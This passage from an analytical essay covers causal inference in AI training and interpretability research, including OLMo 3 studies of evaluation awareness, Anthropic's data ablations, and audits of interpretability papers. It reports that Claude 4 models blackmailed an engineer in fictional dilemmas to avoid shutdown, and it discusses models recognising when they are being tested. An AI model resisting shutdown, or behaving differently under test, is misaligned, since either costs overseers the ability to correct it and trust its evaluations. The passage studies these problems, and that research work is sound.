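The June study sampled eight rollouts for each of 444 prompts, or 3,552 per checkpoint. These rollouts give a fairly precise estimate of how often that checkpoint mentions a test on prompts like these, but they don't show how much the rate would vary if Ai2 repeated the training with the data in a different random order.

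Suppose awareness varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and between repeated training runs with a standard deviation of 4. The standard error for the average result of the training recipe is

√(20²/444 + 4²/1) = 4.1 points

Using ten times as many prompts would reduce it only to 4.0, while testing four training runs on the original 444 prompts would reduce it to 2.2. The preschool mathematics trial had the same constraint because it randomised schools. Testing more children in each school could not have made up for having only a few schools.

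The three awareness studies all used checkpoints from one 32B lineage, so their agreement about RLVR confirms the measurement but doesn't show that another training run would have the same effect. Feng and colleagues varied the seed only for generating text, not for training. The only other lineage in these studies is the 7B model, whose rise from 2.5% to 3.2% after RLVR could be sampling noise. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tests 16 checkpoints of the 7B model on the same 76 tasks, which separates differences between checkpoints from differences between tasks, but all the checkpoints come from one training run.

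The released lineage is also not a random draw from the runs that Ai2 might have produced. For the 32B model, Ai2 tried four learning rates for SFT and several for DPO, and it extended its best RLVR run to make OLMo 3.1. If models that score well on benchmarks also tend to recognise tests, choosing the best run would itself raise test awareness.

Feng and colleagues also looked inside the same three checkpoints and found that the number of neurons responding strongly to remarks about tests increased from SFT to RLVR, as did the average strength of the response. They suggest that during RLVR a model may learn to anticipate what evaluators reward, with awareness as a by-product. But they warn against concluding that RLVR raises awareness through these neurons. Anything else that increased over the same run would show the same pattern.

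Some outsiders have rerun parts of the training instead:

- *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studies whether models notice when researchers alter their activations. The score is the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms. It was −11.5% for the 32B SFT checkpoint and +9.8% for the official DPO checkpoint. The researchers then ran a small version of DPO themselves, with 5,000 of Ai2's examples, and reached +5.8%. That makes it much more credible that DPO caused the change.
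- *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) trained a treated and a control version of OLMo 2 7B, using Ai2's own commands for SFT, DPO and RLVR. The same approach could supply the missing row of the two-by-two design.
- *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applies the same reinforcement learning to many OLMo 2 checkpoints and reports the result for every seed, so readers can see how much the outcome depends on the starting point and how much on chance.
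- For awareness itself, cbai-eval-awareness' *OLMo-3-32B SFT* repeats the first 100 steps of SFT with Ai2's data in the original order. Removing the test-related answers and running those steps again would be a natural next experiment, since the June study found that most of the rise came early in SFT.

### Changing the training data directly

A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by varying the training data on purpose. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic did this in *Teaching Claude Why* to find out why Claude 4 models misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often each copy misbehaved in three such dilemmas.

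| Training data | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| No extra data | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | about 3% |
| The same approach with about three times as much data | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | about 1% |

The last dataset was the smallest, with 3 million tokens against 85 million in the row above, and the least like the test. The model trained on it also did best on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. The copies started from the same model, so differences between them reflect the data and chance variation in training. A fall from 22% to 1% is probably too large to be chance, but the difference between 22% and 15% would be more convincing with repeated runs.

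Kutasov and colleagues then removed steps one at a time from the process that generated the advice. Misalignment rose to 19% when they removed the step in which Claude rewrites the answers to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave). It rose only to 2%, which was within the margin of error, when they removed the step that rewrites the users' questions. Like corrupting one attention head in a working model, removing one step measures what it contributes when all the others are present. Rewriting the questions might matter more if Claude did not rewrite the answers afterwards.

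Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether early training changes the effect of a later stage. They put four versions of a smaller Claude model through the same reinforcement learning. Two of the versions had the same generic SFT, but only one had first trained on documents about the constitution. Measuring both before and after reinforcement learning gives a complete two-by-two design. The benefit of the documents persisted after reinforcement learning, and they report that it "interacts positively with RL". Comparing OLMo 3's released Think checkpoints could not have established this interaction.

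The evidence about the original cause is less complete. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations: that safety training had rewarded the misbehaviour, that training for other abilities had produced it, or that safety training had failed to cover situations where the model acts on its own with tools. They favour the third, partly because alignment improved during reinforcement learning even in the version without the documents. But that reinforcement learning used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so it tests the first explanation reasonably well but is a weak test of the second, which concerns the tasks they left out.

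They attribute the best data's success to the model learning the reasons for good behaviour and applying them to new situations. What the model learned is a mediator, and they assigned only the data. Rewriting an answer to fit the constitution can change its length, tone and level of detail as well as its reasons. A closer test would train one copy of the model on the rewritten answers and another on answers of the same length and tone that recommend the same actions without the ethical reasons.

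## Whether interpretability papers state their causal assumptions

Readers can judge an explanation such as Kutasov and colleagues' more easily if they are told what it assumes. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal parts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, a position paper by Lin and Liu (2026), reports that none of the papers they examined in this field had a section on identification assumptions, the conditions under which the evidence determines a single answer.

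### An audit of 10 papers and another of 30

The study contains two audits, which is why some accounts of it mention 10 papers and others 30. Lin and Liu chose the 10 papers in the smaller audit by hand to cover several methods: finding circuits, patching activations, training sparse autoencoders, probing, and causal abstraction (which looks for the steps of a proposed algorithm inside a network). The 10 include the indirect-object study of GPT-2.

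| | Smaller audit | Larger audit |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 10 | 30 |
| Coders | 1 | 2 |
| What they read | Abstract and relevant parts of the main text | Title, abstract, method, venue and year |
| Papers with a section on identification assumptions | 0 | 0 |
| Papers that treat a validation score as causal support | 5, and 3 more in part | 19 or 26, depending on how disagreements are settled |

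The zero out of 30 adds little, even though it looks like the stronger result. An abstract rarely shows whether a paper has a section on assumptions, so the coders would probably have found none even if several of the papers had one. The finding therefore rests on the 10 papers, and Lin and Liu acknowledge that a hand-picked sample cannot show how common the omission is. Six of those 10 partly discussed their assumptions.

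The two coders also disagreed often, giving the same code for disclosure of assumptions to 57% of the papers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Lin and Liu argue that the disagreement supports their case, because clear statements would have been easy to code. It could equally mean that the coding categories were vague.

The last row of the table concerns the use of scores, such as how much of the model's performance a circuit preserves. Researchers often report a score as evidence that they have found the mechanism. The score measures what happened when they intervened, but other mechanisms might have produced the same score. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this in one of the 10 papers. Changing a model's activations along what seemed to be the right direction for a feature changed the model's behaviour as expected, but so did activating a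 direction at right angles to that one.

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Leask and colleagues found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same model. Which candidate mediators are found therefore depends partly on the autoencoder's size. In the larger audit, under the stricter way of settling disagreements, all six autoencoder papers were classed as treating a validation score as causal support, compared with two of the seven papers on activation patching.

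Lin and Liu's coding can be harsh on papers that test an assumption without having a section that lists it. They record no test in the indirect-object study that could have counted against its claims, but its researchers tested whether their circuit was complete and reported that it fell short.

### The proposed rule

Lin and Liu want conferences such as NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML to add five requirements to their submission checklists. Authors would have to:

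- say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim or reporting an association;
- name the identification strategy behind any causal claim;
- list the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons and evidence for each;
- give a test or sensitivity analysis for each core assumption, or say what finding would count against it;
- explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

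The rule covers only papers that use causal language, so an engineer who describes her results in other terms could ignore it. Lin and Liu do not ask authors to adopt any particular theory of causation. They model the rule on econometrics, where authors usually state at the start why their data support a causal conclusion.

The indirect-object study's claim that 26 heads are how GPT-2 solves the task depends on three assumptions: the circuit includes every pathway that matters, patching does not activate a parallel circuit, and the logit difference captures the behaviour. An experimenter can measure how much corrupting a head lowers the logit difference without assuming any of these. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the same distinction. A component's mediated effect is identified, because the experimenter knows the whole model and the intervention, but the claim that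 a mechanism is located in that component is not.

Lin and Liu concede that authors might fill the new section with boilerplate. Authors can also state the wrong assumption, as Kumaran and colleagues did in the confidence study. Even so, reviewers can check an assumption that is written down.

### Mediation studies in psychology and medicine

Researchers who study people have had formal conditions for mediation analysis for decades, and many ignore them. Stuart and colleagues reviewed 206 mediation analyses in psychology and psychiatry. According to *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* (Schuler, Coffman and colleagues, 2024), only about 25% of these had full temporal ordering, with the treatment before the mediator and the mediator before the outcome, though the review's own abstract gives about 20%. Fewer than half controlled for confounders, a minority stated their assumptions,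 and under 5% included any sensitivity analysis.

Reporting is no better in health research. *A Systematic Review of the Reporting Quality of Observational Studies* examined 50 studies and found that 72% did not clearly report how they dealt with mediator-outcome confounding. It cites a review by Vo and colleagues in which 57% of randomised trials did not report adjusting for such confounders.

These percentages are not directly comparable with Lin and Liu's, because Stuart and colleagues mostly counted what researchers did, while Lin and Liu counted what researchers wrote. Patching also avoids some of the problems that the psychology review found. A network's earlier layers run before its later ones, so the order of events is known, and the experimenter sets the mediator herself. An interpretability researcher who leaves out an assumption may still get the right number but explain it wrongly,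 whereas a psychologist who leaves out a confounder usually gets the wrong number.

The reviews suggest how a disclosure rule might fare. Mediation researchers already have a similar reporting guideline, AGReMA. Under AGReMA, authors should state their assumptions, discuss whether they are plausible and report sensitivity analyses. Schuler and colleagues point out that it covers only reporting, not the analysis itself, and that its success depends on editors, reviewers, funders and researchers. Psychology seems a closer precedent for interpretability than econometrics, but a less encouraging one, because most researchers did not discuss the conditions for a valid analysis even after these were published.

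### Many explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested whether only one explanation meets the usual criteria. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit. For each circuit, they deleted the rest of the network and tested whether the circuit still gave the right answers.

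In this network, 85 circuits passed. The researchers then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with its activations. They found an average of 536 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and searched the network for places that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

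The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the final layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. But that network's hidden layers had only three neurons each, so the result is weak evidence about large models.

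The counts are high partly because the test is permissive. A circuit passes if it can do the task alone, even if the full network also relies on other parts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. Two neurons, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either is 1. A alone, B alone and the pair all reproduce the network's behaviour. Preferring the smallest circuit does not decide between A and B, because they are the same size.

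Intervening on A and B separately can distinguish these explanations. If the input is 0 and the experimenter sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the explanation that uses only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the explanation that uses only A in the same way, which leaves only the explanation that uses both. This is harder in a large model because redundant pathways may operate only in some contexts, and researchers do not know in advance which interventions will separate them.

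### Naming the quantity and the remaining explanations

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) asks authors to state the quantity they want to know, the interventions that are relevant to it, and the explanations they cannot distinguish using their evidence. In the example with A and B, an author who had tested only whole circuits would report that A, B or both could be responsible.

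They use refusal as an example. If a classifier can predict refusal from a layer's activations, a researcher may say that the layer contains that information, but not that it computes refusal, because an earlier layer might affect both the activations and the refusal. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, she may say that the intervention has that effect on the prompts she tested, but not that she has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the intervention will work on new jailbreaks.

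Joshi and colleagues set a higher standard for counterfactual claims about a single prompt, such as which change would have stopped a particular jailbreak. They call these claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic when the model's weights are fixed and the researcher has a specific change to test, because she can rerun the prompt with that change. Their caution is more justified for interventions she has not run, or for changes she can describe only in words, such as making the model "more honest".

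### Comparing a trained network with random ones

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The neuroscientists had run a very large number of statistical tests without correcting for how many they ran.

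The paper repeats the demonstration with BERT, an early language model from Google, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for activity that correlated with whether each review was positive. Several correlations passed the usual threshold for significance, and a classifier trained on the activations predicted the sentiment better than chance. A random network has learned nothing about sentiment, so these results cannot show that it computes sentiment.

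A correction for multiple tests removes the correlations, as the paper acknowledges. The classifier needs a different comparison. The researchers trained classifiers on the real BERT and on 100 randomised copies, using 1,000 sentences, and calculated

p = (1 + number of random copies that do at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

If 7 of the 100 random copies matched the real model, p would be 8/101, or about 0.08. Every layer of the real BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random copies. In a similar test on parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies.

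Random networks do well because the words carry much of the information, and random layers preserve some of it. A third experiment shows this with place names and a small model called Pythia. The model's input representations alone explained about 45% of the variation in the places' latitude and longitude, and the outputs of random layers still explained about 38%. The real model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, which is evidence that training added something.

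These experiments test classifiers, which measure only association. A fully random network is less useful as a control for patching, because it cannot name "Mary" or refuse a request. Milder controls include randomising one block of layers or using a partly trained checkpoint. Anthropic's random features and the random neurons in the study of refusal served a similar purpose. Such tests can take little compute, since 20 random versions are enough for a p-value below 0.05.

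### Choosing the mediator

The 2026 journal version of the survey by Mueller and colleagues focuses instead on which parts of a model to use as mediators. In their view, the field has little shared theory and most studies invent their own evaluations, so they offer mediation analysis as a common framework. Neurons are easy to find but may be harder to interpret than learned features, which take more work to find. They recommend searching for new kinds of mediator, including nonlinear ones, and comparing them with standard evaluations.

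This is compatible with stricter disclosure, and Mueller also co-authored the paper by Joshi and colleagues, but it suggests a different priority. Listing every assumption does little to improve a study whose mediator combines two things that affect behaviour differently, as "evaluation awareness" did when it covered suspicion of both capability tests and safety tests.

Researchers cannot use identification results to make this choice, because those results assume that the variables are already defined. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán argues that asking whether obesity causes death is too vague, because losing weight through exercise, surgery or illness can affect survival differently. "Honesty" in a language model is at least as vague. A researcher can measure the effect of adding a direction to the activations very precisely, but she has to judge from examples whether that direction should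 be called "honesty".

The choice is not arbitrary, however, because evidence can show that a proposed variable is too coarse, even if it cannot show that a definition is the right one. Joshi and colleagues describe a kind of autoencoder that provably recovers whichever concepts vary separately in its training data. If sentiment and topic always change together in that data, the autoencoder cannot separate them, whatever the researcher calls the result.

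Researchers can also let others challenge the judgement by publishing the definition, the instructions for any model that applies it, and a sample of human-labelled cases. Such definitions helped explain why the studies of OLMo 3 seemed to disagree.

### Using an explanation that is not unique

Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique at all. On a pragmatic view, it is good enough if it helps people predict or control a model. Makelov and colleagues warned that patching a direction can work through a normally dormant pathway. Wu and colleagues took the pragmatic view in their reply, arguing that the explanations their own method finds still predict and change behaviour.

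This defence is reasonable when all the remaining explanations agree about the task at hand. In the network with neurons A and B, a researcher can use either neuron to predict the output from the input. But if she believes that only A matters and deletes it to remove the behaviour, she will fail. She can decide what to do without a unique explanation, but she needs to know whether the explanations she has not ruled out would lead her to different actions.

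Interpretability papers in safety research often state their causal assumptions, because the important cases are ones that nobody has tested. For example, neurons that raise refusal on benchmarks of harmful requests might detect harm, or they might detect tests. Both explanations fit the benchmark results, but they lead to different predictions about a harmful request that does not look like a test.
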